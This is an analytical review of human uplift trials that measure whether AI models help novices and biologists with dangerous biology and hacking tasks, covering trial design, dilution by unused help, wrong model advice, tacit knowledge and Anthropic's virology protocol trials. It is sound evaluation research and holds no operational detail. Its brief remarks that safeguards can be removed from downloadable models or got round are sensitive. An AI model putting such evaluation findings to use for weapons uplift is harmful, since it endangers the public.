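Participants also had little training. RAND gave its teams a two-page introduction. OpenAI taught people to ask for step-by-step reasoning and supporting evidence, warned them about common failures, and gave them time to practise. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to an arm. The training included exercises on analysing images and documents, but no examples from the laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more skill than this training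 provided, and that future trials could offer more frequent training.

There is little evidence that ordinary experience with chatbots makes up for this. In the GPT-4 study, about half of the students but very few of the experts used language models every day. OpenAI found no relation between previous use and accuracy. At Active Site, people in the model arm who reported more experience with language models were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both analyses were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Everyday use may also teach people little about getting help with an unfamiliar experiment.

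Participants in the Los Alamos pilot had more support. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers encouraged them to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, and an expert could help anyone who was stuck write another prompt. Such support makes a trial a better measure of what a model can offer a well-advised user, but a worse measure of what a novice would achieve alone.

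### People who did not use what they had

Participants in the GPT-4 study could choose how much to use the model, and a small share of both experts and students never used it. OpenAI acknowledged that its results might therefore understate what the model could do, but argued that this was realistic because attackers might also wrongly dismiss AI. That is a good defence if the aim is to estimate the average benefit among everyone with access, but less convincing if the main worry is the few attackers who would use the model well.

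At Active Site, people in the model arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their total use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Two of the 77 people dropped out within 48 hours without opening the tools.

Hong and colleagues also found no record of image uploads by 40% of the model arm, although a photograph could help a model work out why an experiment was failing. They could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models, so some of these people may have sent images to Anthropic's Claude. It is unclear how much images would have helped, and Righetti thinks finding out will take more data. In early tests at Los Alamos, volunteers found a version of ChatGPT with video and audio distracting and mostly relied on its text.

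People can also use a model but not trust it enough. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 83% of the novices with models tried to verify answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The researchers think relying too little on the models may partly explain why people with models did worse than the models alone.

### How unused help shrinks the measured effect

Suppose some people in the model arm use the model effectively and everyone else does no better or worse than with the internet alone. Then:

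observed effect = share who use the model effectively × effect among them

If using the model effectively raises a test score by 10 points and 60% of the model arm do so, the average gain is 6 points. The required sample grows with the inverse square of that share, so a trial that would need 100 people per arm if everyone used the model effectively needs about 280 (100 / 0.6²).

The reverse problem, often called contamination, occurs when people in the internet arm use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists it among the threats to a trial's validity. If these people benefit too, the observed effect depends on the difference in the share of effective users between the two arms.

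| Effective users, model arm | Effective users, internet arm | Observed gain, if the true gain is 10 points | Sample needed, compared with full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 times |
| 60% | 0% | 6 | 2.8 times |
| 60% | 5% | 5.5 | 3.3 times |
| 60% | 15% | 4.5 | 4.9 times |
| 30% | 0% | 3 | 11 times |

Because of dilution, a null result can leave room for a larger effect among people who used the models effectively. On Active Site's primary outcome, the model arm's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. If only 60% of the model arm used the models effectively, the upper limit for those people would be 6.9 / 0.6, or about 11.5 points, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 18%. The 60% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real share.

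The correction can't turn a null result into evidence of uplift, though. Dividing by 0.6 scales the estimate and its uncertainty equally, so the p-value stays the same. It also leaves a negative estimate negative. If ineffective users lose time on the model and do worse than they would have without it, the simple formula fails, and the trial's result could be negative even though effective users benefit.

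### AI use in the internet arm

Besides blocking AI tools in the laboratory, Active Site told the internet arm not to use them elsewhere for help with the study. In a survey at the end, 65 of the 76 people in that arm said they had never used AI tools during the study. Two said they had used them once, two said they had used them in up to a quarter of sessions, and seven gave no answer.

Even if all seven had used AI, the total would be 11 people, or 14% of the arm. The four who admitted using it did so rarely, so they probably got much less help than people with daily access. Contamination is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect, unless many more people used AI without admitting it.

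Excluding the four internet-arm participants who admitted using AI changed none of Hong and colleagues' conclusions, but for the primary outcome this was almost certain in advance. Even if all four had been among the internet arm's five finishers, removing them would have left one finisher out of 72, compared with four out of 77 in the model arm, and the difference would still not have been significant (p = 0.20). The small number of people who admitted using AI is better evidence against serious contamination than the repeated analysis is.

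Other trials used different checks. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone in the internet arm who used generative AI. It also confiscated the experts' phones and had a proctor watch their screens in person, but did neither for the students. Zhang and colleagues logged all model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely because most people doing the written tasks worked on site and were paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers.

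### Did heavier users do better?

If too little use explains Active Site's result, people who used the models more might have succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues tested this only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They found no significant relation between success and the average number of tokens per session (odds ratio per standard deviation 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) or the number of images uploaded (0.95, 0.59 to 1.52).

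This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that people just needed to use the models more. But it is also a null result with a wide confidence interval. The token data are compatible with heavier users having anywhere from about 30% lower odds of success to 2.7 times the odds.

The comparison is also not randomized, because participants chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more questions than someone whose cells are growing well, so difficulty can cause heavy use, which could hide a real benefit. Ability may have a similar effect, because participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture and may have needed fewer prompts.

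The number of tokens doesn't measure skill either, because one well-chosen question can help more than many vague ones. Everyone in the trial was a laboratory novice with the same four hours of training, so there may have been few highly skilled users to compare with the rest. Participants could also easily get step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models. Skill in prompting might matter more in molecular cloning, where they struggled to get accurate help.

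A better test would randomly assign some people in the model arm to several weeks of training, or to a coach who can use the models well but knows no biology. If these people did no better than the rest of the arm, poor elicitation would be a much less likely explanation for a null result.

### The product and the underlying model

The null results for RAND's teams and OpenAI's students come from tests of products with their safeguards in place. At most, each result supports the claim that similar people get little extra help from that product while its safeguards work as they did in the trial. That claim can be useful to a developer that runs the model on its own servers and controls who has access. It becomes unreliable if people find better ways around the safeguards or the developer relaxes them.

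A null result from a trial in which the model refused requests cannot show that the model is unable to give dangerous help, because it may be capable of helping but refuse to. The result is also of little use for assessing a model that anyone can download and modify, since users may be able to remove the safeguards.

To make an inability argument, a developer needs a null result for the underlying model. That means testing a version that does not refuse, with good tools and people who know how to use it, in a trial large enough to rule out a worrying effect. OpenAI's experts had a version that did not refuse, but they lacked good tools. Active Site switched off the safety classifiers and used harmless tasks that gave the models less reason to refuse, so its results mostly show what the models could do for briefly trained novices. Hong and colleagues warn that these results may not be a suitable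 worst-case estimate.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which safeguards were active in a test, and recommends testing a model both with and without them. If neither version helps people in a precise enough trial, the developer has some evidence that the model lacks the ability. If only the version without safeguards helps, the case for release depends on how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

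A version of a model that doesn't refuse requests doesn't necessarily show the most the model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than versions without them, possibly because the extra training used to remove refusals made those versions less capable.

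## Wrong advice that users could not recognise

Unused help shrinks a model's measured effect towards zero, but wrong advice can make it negative, because people who follow it may do worse than they would have with the internet alone.

### How errors cancel out help

A novice asks a model which materials an experiment needs, and the model confidently gives the wrong answer. The novice doesn't know enough to doubt it, and spends days on work that can't succeed. When the experiment fails, the novice may blame clumsy technique and repeat the same procedure more carefully. A more suspicious novice catches the mistake by checking every answer against other sources, but this can take as long as finding the answer there without the model.

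Small error rates add up over a project. If a model is right 85% of the time on each of four essential choices, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 52% of the time. Suppose a novice succeeds 20% of the time with the internet and 40% of the time with a fully correct plan from the model, but always fails with a plan that contains an error. A novice who trusts the model completely then succeeds 21% of the time, barely more often than with the internet.

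The table shows a harder project, where the model gets the whole plan right only 40% of the time. The internet arm again succeeds 20% of the time.

| Users in the model arm | Share of the arm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 60% | 16% |
| Check every answer and lose the time saved | 20% | 20% |
| Spot wrong answers quickly and use the internet instead | 20% | 28% |
| **Whole model arm** | **100%** | **19.2%** |

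The model arm does slightly worse than the internet arm on average, although a fifth of its members are 40% more likely to succeed than they would be without the model. A larger trial would not reveal this benefit, because it would only measure the model arm's 19.2% average more precisely. Researchers would have to test beforehand which participants can judge the model's answers, then compare the arms within that group. An attacker with some training might well be able to judge the answers too.

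If the model got the whole plan right 90% of the time instead of 40%, the arm's success rate would rise to 33%, even if users behaved as before. Users who trusted the model would gain the most, from 16% to 36%. That fits the study by Zhang and colleagues, where models working alone did well and the more deferential novices scored higher.

### What RAND's teams said about checking

In RAND's planning exercise, the four teams with model B scored 0.56 points lower on average than the internet teams. Mouton and colleagues suggested that the teams with model B may have either accepted inaccurate information without checking it or lost time by checking. They concluded that their data couldn't show which explanation was right.

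The comments that teams made in their debriefs can be set beside their scores.

| Scenario | What the team with model B reported | Score compared with the internet team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It had got the information it needed | 1.23 lower |
| 2 | The answers seemed "pretty strong" but took time to get | 1.08 lower |
| 3 | The model was forthcoming, but its answers needed more and more checking | 0.33 lower |
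| 4 | The model may have slowed the team down, and with checking was perhaps "a net neutral" | 0.38 higher |

The two teams that were happy with the model scored more than a point below their internet counterparts, while the two that complained about checking scored about the same as theirs. This fits the mechanism, but four teams is a very small sample. The internet team in scenario 4 spent a page disputing its scenario, which made it easy to beat. The debriefs also don't record how much checking each team did.

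A mistake in a plan is also not proof that the mistake came from a model. The team with model A in scenario 3 got the lowest biology score, partly because the experts found details that were confusing or wrong. But that team had found the model so unhelpful that it mostly used Google.

### Trained biologists and a risk they had not heard of

People with more training can also be misled when a question is new to them. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested this just before a group of scientists published a 299-page report on the dangers of a hypothetical engineered organism. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, co-wrote the report. Most of the group had at first doubted that the organism could be catastrophic, so the danger was not obvious even to specialists.

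He gave 12 people with graduate training in biology one hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released the organism. None of them knew about the report. He randomly assigned ten to use web search and Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model, and two to use web search alone. Copies of the same model then graded the answers against a rubric based on the report.

| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
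|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search | 28.5 on average |
| Two biologists with web search alone | 43.5 on average |
| A magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, prompted by Esvelt | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, prompted by Esvelt | 5 |

The difference between the two groups was not significant, but one group had only two people, so the result could hardly have been informative. If either of them had scored 30 points lower, the groups would have had the same average.

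The transcripts are more useful than the averages. The model tended to say early on that a basic obstacle would stop the organism from growing. This sounded reasonable but was wrong. Participants who accepted it stopped looking for several of the effects that counted towards their rubric score, and so lost points on many later questions.

Esvelt got a score of 80 from the same model in 15 minutes while trying not to give it any hints. He asked for examples and told it to reconsider its claims, whether or not they were right. This suggests that the model could reason its way to the correct answer, but that people who didn't already suspect the danger had no reason to press it.

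The score of 80 probably overestimates what a neutral but persistent user would get. Esvelt knew which lines of questioning were dead ends, and he acknowledges that this almost certainly raised the score and that his prompts may have leaked information. The model also graded its own summary and may have scored it too high. Still, Haiku's score of 5 under similar prompting shows that his guidance alone was not enough to produce a high score.

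Esvelt proposes that models pass through four stages. At first they can't explain a new threat even to an expert who knows about it. Next they can explain it to that expert, then to experts who don't know about it, and finally to unskilled users. On this account, a null result among uninformed biologists can be an early warning if the same model does well with an informed one. The scheme is based on one threat and two models, and Esvelt calls the experiment a case study. But it suggests a simple addition to any uplift trial, which is to have an expert who knows the answers question the model too.

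### Faster requests, but no more often correct

In Active Site's laboratory trial, the models' errors mattered most in molecular cloning, the one core task in which slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without them. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and other materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They then joined the pieces, grew and purified the product, and sent it for sequencing. A mistake in the first step could therefore go unnoticed until the end.

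Hong and colleagues found that people in the model arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than people in the internet arm, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. The transcripts show that starting sooner helped so little because the models frequently made errors when analysing DNA sequences and recommending specific materials, which cloning required but cell culture did not.

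Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason models help novices less than their high scores on biology benchmarks imply. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language. An expert user can also tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete and ask a better question, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next. Most of the trial's participants had very little biology experience, with 84% scoring 10 or less on a 30-point survey of it.

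The researchers also point out that participants in the model arm lost confidence in the models as the trial went on. Both arms reported similar frustration and effort throughout, so they attribute the decline to the models and not to the difficulty of the tasks. That is reasonable, but people can also lose confidence in a tool because their own technique keeps failing.

### Recounting who had a workable plan

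When the trial's results came out, nobody had worked out how often bad advice had ruined an experiment. Righetti's article for METR (2026) listed how to find the models' errors in hundreds of pages of chat as an open problem. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND studied this problem and published their results in November 2026.

Rodriguez and colleagues used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants had done, and analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They started with the choice of DNA pieces in the cloning task, which is done entirely on a computer. They chose this step because they expected models to be good at it, the rest of the task depended on it, and they could check it against the laboratory notebooks.

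The original analysis counted a participant as correct if the request for materials included the right pieces, even alongside wrong ones. Of the 60 people in the model arm who requested any materials, 56 succeeded at this step by that count. Only 12 of them went on to make the right product, so the other 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed at the laboratory bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked up which pieces each person had really used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

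| What happened to the 77 people in the model arm | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right pieces but the wrong method | Not identified | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 ended up with a plan that could not have worked. Of the other 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The original count implied a success rate of 21% in the lab.

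Rodriguez and colleagues are right to say only that the rate "could be as high as" 41%. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so those who chose wrongly might have done worse even with the right materials. The rate also comes from only 29 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

Using the last attempt also misclassifies anyone who starts with the right pieces, fails because of poor technique and then switches to the wrong ones. Each such person is counted in the "wrong pieces" row, which makes the 41% too high. Comparing each person's first attempt with their last would show how often this happened.

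These counts also cover only the model arm, and people using only the internet had to make the same choice. The null result can't be explained just by people with models often choosing badly. The models' advice would also have to have been no better on balance than what people could find for themselves, and the similar rates of correct requests in the two arms suggest that this was the case.

A rough calculation shows that bad advice alone could plausibly account for the lack of uplift on the cloning task. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people in the model arm would have completed the task instead of 12. Fourteen people in the internet arm completed it. The risk ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85, and the difference would have been significant in the trial's one-sided test. This scenario is close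 to a best case for the models.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several serious mistakes they found in older models. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right. The older models also did much worse when a prompt was badly written. This is a serious problem for novices, who often can't write a good prompt because they don't know which details are relevant.

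### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Some commentators took Active Site's null result as confirmation that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse, since a chatbot can describe a technique but can't give anyone the skill that comes from practice. If that is right, the barrier should hold for later models too.

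The participants' ratings are good evidence that novices like to see a technique demonstrated, but weak evidence that AI can't help them. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But people in the internet arm had no models to compare it with, and people in the model arm could divide their votes among models from three companies. They did divide their use, with OpenAI's models producing about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%, and they used models more than any single website. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality or better interfaces could convey some of what text can't.

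In SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating tacit knowledge as one barrier. They order laboratory skills by how long each takes to learn. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills.

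Jia and colleagues argue that these skills are easy to acquire, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a synthetic biology competition each year. Most of these people had teachers, so we can't tell from these figures how quickly someone learns alone. Active Site's trial is better evidence, because more than half of the participants in its internet arm kept human cells growing through three rounds without any instruction from staff. Hong and colleagues call this success rate much higher than anticipated and say it challenges the belief that the task depends on mentoring, although it was close to the rate they had assumed when planning the trial.

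The results across tasks also don't fit well with the idea that the barrier was purely tacit. Active Site reports modest signs that models helped on tasks involving tacit knowledge, most clearly in cell culture, but found no gain in cloning, which began with a choice made at a computer. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if hands-on skill were the main limit on what models could add. In that case, they should have helped most with choices made at a computer and least with delicate manual work.

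But hands-on difficulty still mattered after the recount. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan failed. In virus production, only 18% of the model arm succeeded, even though Active Site supplied most of the biological components. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the tacit-knowledge explanation probably looked stronger than it was because the original count didn't show how many plans were bad.

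### What each side should expect from a repeat

Both sides should expect people with newer models to choose the right materials more often, but they disagree about how many will then complete the cloning task. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, most of the people who now get a workable plan will still fail at the lab work, and the number who complete the task will stay close to 12. The success rate among people with a workable plan might even fall below 41%, because less able participants would now reach that stage. If bad advice is the main barrier, the number who complete the task should move towards 25. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

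The trial's primary outcome would be a poor test of this disagreement. Of the 12 people in the model arm who succeeded at cloning, four also completed the other core tasks. If 25 people succeeded at cloning and the same share completed the rest, about eight would finish. A significant result would need 13, assuming five people in the internet arm finished, as before. So a repeat of the same size could easily produce another null result even if SecureBio is right about cloning. Researchers would learn more from how many people choose correctly and how many of those succeed.

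Researchers could also separate the two explanations without waiting for a better model, by giving some novices a correct plan written by an expert. If most of them still failed, better advice from a model would not help much either.

### Have the errors gone?

Newer models have corrected some of the mistakes in Active Site's transcripts, but they still make others. Hong and colleagues note that their cloning task was simpler than much real work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on complete designs and procedures. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable procedure on 27% of attempts. It solved 36 of the 50 tasks (72%) at least once in ten attempts at each.

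An expert who could pick out the good procedure from ten answers would have one for 72% of the tasks, while a novice who took the first answer would have one for 27%. The gap is a rough measure of how much it helps to be able to recognise a correct answer. The failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. Most were near misses that an experienced molecular biologist would catch in a routine check but a novice could not.

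Models have a similar problem deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two models met about 41% of the criteria, which came from the laboratories' actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the knowledge they needed but, as in Esvelt's experiment, somebody had to know where to direct them.

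Models do better on well-documented technical work. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, leading models consistently matched or outperformed biologists with PhDs on such steps, but their results were more mixed where a task called for creativity. A repeat of Active Site's trial would therefore probably find far fewer bad choices of materials, but still some misleading advice.

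### Why such a null result expires

A trial that finds no uplift because the model gave bad advice has correctly shown that the model gives these users little help, whereas a trial with too few teams or too few successes can miss real uplift. It is still a mistake to apply the finding to later models or to treat it as evidence of how hard the work is.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) estimated how quickly such facts go out of date. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. They found that 44% had expired and another 34% had weakened. Most of the expired findings were about failures of capability. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake,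 but recent models rarely invent references.

Models still invented facts in specialised fields, though the problem had lessened, which fits the mixed results on laboratory benchmarks. Queen and Zou chose well-known findings and did not repeat any large laboratory trial, so their percentages can't be used to predict when an uplift result will stop holding. But an uplift result that depends on a model's mistakes belongs to the group of findings that most often stopped holding.

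Uplift trials are also slow. Active Site's took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to METR, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Putting the participants' questions to each new model is much quicker. It can show whether the errors behind the null result are still there, though not whether novices would now succeed. If the errors are gone, a developer can no longer use the null result to argue that a new model can't help, though the result still holds for the models that Active Site tested.

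## Trials that did find uplift and how they differ

Several trials have found that models help people a great deal, so the method can detect uplift when it is large enough. If the same generation of models produced large uplift in one trial and none in another, the models' general weakness can't fully explain the null result.

The best comparison is between two trials published in February 2026, both of which gave novices the leading models of 2025. Active Site's participants worked in a laboratory, while participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio answered written questions and wrote code.

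### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, answered six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one arm for a long task that usually involved coding.

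The model arm did better on seven of the eight sets. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, accuracy was 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On questions about working with human pathogens, it was 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. Both arms scored zero on one of the programming tasks, which is a floor effect.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is about 3.5 times as high. The paper's abstract reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. With a starting accuracy of 5%, the interval for the ratio of accuracies would be roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The uplift is still large, although novices with models got more than four out of five answers wrong.

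Ten people could produce such a clear result because each worked both with and without models. Comparing each person's results in the two conditions removes most of the variation between people, which made RAND's result so imprecise. The ten also supplied nearly 400 answers. But they are a small sample of novices, and some participants in the study already had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts.

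Novices with models also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The comparison favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30, so it doesn't show that novices with models match experts' ability.

The abstract also mentions "up to 13 hours", but only one task allowed that long, and it was the one set where the model arm did not do better. About 15 people took part, and the model arm scored 53.4% compared with 58.2% for the internet arm. Everyone received the published paper describing the method they needed, so nobody had to find it. Zhang and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that this removed much of the help a model could give. The overall uplift comes mostly from much shorter tasks.

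### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Anthropic describes its trials in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes a trial from the Claude Opus 4 card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the group with model access used a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as "notable".

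In a second series of trials, people with PhD-level training in biology were asked to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders used a detailed rubric and also counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Any one of these mistakes would ruin the whole procedure.

| Model used | Average score, from 0 to 1 | Average critical failures | Score compared with the internet arm |
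|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 9.6 | 1.32 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 5.8 | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 0.64 | 4.3 | About 1.7 or 2.4 times |

The Opus 4.5 trial compared 10 people who used the model with a control group of 11 who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score more than twice the control group's would be an important signal, and the result fell just short. The ratio would have reached two if one person in the control group had scored about 0.06 lower. The text of the system card gives no confidence interval for the ratio.

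The time allowed also affected the ratio. The Opus 4 groups had two days and the Opus 4.5 groups had four. The published ratios imply that the internet arm's average rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. Against the earlier internet arm, the uplift from Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4 times. Anthropic was right to compare each model group with people who had the same amount of time, but the ratio depends heavily on how a handful of people without a model scored.

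People using Opus 4.6 scored lower than those using the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic mentions one possible reason, which is that the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four. Chance is another, since each group had ten people. The Opus 4.6 card also gives averages of 0.61 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, slightly different from those in the table. Score differences of this size don't reliably show which model helps more.

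For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared 12 people using the model with six using only the internet, and reported that the people with the model wrote significantly better protocols. Everyone had 16 hours, spread over three days. Anthropic shows the average scores only in a chart, and published readings of the internet group's average differ (0.37 and 0.27), so the table has two ratios. Anthropic doesn't mention random assignment in its descriptions of these virology trials, so the people with the model may have been stronger to begin with.

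Nobody wrote a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. If the trial had counted only workable protocols, every group would have scored zero and the result would have been null. Active Site's primary outcome was all-or-nothing in this way, and its measures of partial progress leaned towards uplift. Some of the difference between positive and null results therefore comes from how the trials scored success.

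Anthropic also had the model write the protocol alone five times. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for biologists using the model. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, people using the model did no better than the model alone.

A separate trial in the Opus 4.6 system card tested more creative work. Twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Anthropic reports that the group with a model scored about twice as high as the internet group, but no plan was widely judged highly creative or likely to succeed.

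### Newer models and missing comparison groups

Some of Anthropic's later exercises had no internet-only group for comparison. In the "catastrophic biology scenario uplift trial" for Mythos Preview, all ten participants had the model. Five teams of three took part in a similar trial for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that the teams felt moderate to high uplift on most steps, and that every plan had critical gaps. The gaps are evidence about what people with the model could achieve, but the teams' impressions are weak evidence of uplift, as Meta's hacking trial showed.

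Anthropic also paired six biologists with specialists in using language models and asked each pair to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outscored all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. The pairs did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Nobody did the task without the model, so the trial can't confirm that estimate.

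When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, pairs with specialists scored slightly higher than those with general biologists. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished without the model. Every pair again had the model, so the exercise measured how much specialist knowledge still mattered when people had it.

Comparable trials from other developers are rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several biology tests of OpenAI's model, including predicting the results of unpublished experiments, running a simulated laboratory, and having two pandemic experts look for dangerous ideas. None of the tests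 he describes compares people with and without the model.

### The main trials side by side

The table leaves out pilots with 12 or fewer people. Years refer to the models, except for the Gupta and Yu trials, where they refer to publication. Brackets contain 95% intervals, some calculated from published scores.

| Trial | Users | Task and outcome | Time per person | Sample | Effect of the model |
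|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2023 | Teams of researchers | Attack plan, scored 1 to 9 | Up to 80 hours | 12 teams | −0.22 points (−1.25 to +0.80) |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Biologists with PhDs | Written answers, accuracy from 1 to 10 | Up to 5 hours | 50 people | +0.88 points (about −0.2 to +1.9) |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Students | Written answers, accuracy from 1 to 10 | Up to 5 hours | 50 people | +0.25 points, not significant |
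| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | Pairs with varied training | Attack plan, expert scores | 6 hours | Not published | Not significant |
| Wan and colleagues, 2024 | Hacking novices | Practice attack, phases completed | 1 hour in each condition | 31 people | 22% more phases, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues, 2025 | Laboratory novices | Success on all three core tasks | 156 hours | 153 people | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
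| Aguirre and colleagues, 2025 | Novices and more technical people | Practice attack, completion | 8 hours | 157 people | Mostly not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Biology novices | Written and coding tasks, accuracy | Mostly up to 1.5 hours, at most 13 | 57 people | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5, 2025 | PhD-level biologists | Virology protocol, rubric score | 16 hours | 21 people | 1.97 times the score |
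| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, 2026 | Biologists with PhDs | Creative biology, expert scores | Up to 20 hours | 20 people | About 2 times the score |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | PhD-level biologists | Virology protocol, rubric score | 16 hours | 18 people | About 1.7 or 2.4 times the score, significant |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Non-experts | Attack plan, expert scores | 2 days | 35 to 49 people per group | Material uplift for radiological weapons |
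| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | People with varied hacking experience | Practice attack, score | 8 hours | 20 pairs | Higher score in 90% of pairs (68% to 99%) |

None of the trials with models from 2023 or 2024 found significant uplift by its own main test, while most trials with the newest models did. Better models are probably part of the reason. But model date doesn't explain why results differed among the trials with 2025 models, where people gained a lot on written work but showed no clear overall gain in the laboratory or on full practice attacks. The table has no laboratory trial with a 2026 model, so it can't show whether laboratory results have caught up with written ones.

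### The same model generation on paper and in the laboratory

The result of Active Site's laboratory trial was imprecise, so the trial might have missed an uplift as large as the one found on written tasks. We can check this by applying the odds ratio from the written tasks to the laboratory results, although the two trials involved different people and tasks.

| Laboratory outcome | Successes with models if the odds ratio were 4.16 | Successes if it were 2.63 | Actual successes, out of 77 |
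|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64 | 59 | 53 |
| Molecular cloning | 37 | 29 | 12 |
| Virus production | 28 | 20 | 14 |
| All three core tasks | 17 | 12 | 4 |

An odds ratio of 4.16 on the core sequence would mean a risk ratio of about 3.4, which is above Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62. An odds ratio of 2.63, the lower end of the range from the written tasks, would mean a risk ratio of about 2.4, which the laboratory result can't exclude.

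The models helped much less with molecular cloning in the laboratory than they did on the written tasks. Even the lower odds ratio would have doubled the cloning success rate, but the laboratory trial's interval for cloning ends at 1.69. For the other two core tasks, cell culture and virus production, the laboratory trial was too imprecise to show a difference, and its results are compatible with an odds ratio of 4.16.

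A general lack of biological knowledge in the models can't explain the cloning result, because models of the same generation greatly improved novices' answers to technical questions, including questions about laboratory work. But experts had worded those questions, whereas the laboratory novices had to work out what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of these novices ended up with cloning plans that could not have worked.

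*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both trials, concludes that the "cognitive bottlenecks" to dangerous biology are breaking down faster than the physical ones. That fits the overall pattern but not the cloning task, where many people failed at a choice they could make on a computer. Molecular biology was also the only set with expert scores in which novices using models still scored below the experts (25.3% against 32.5%).

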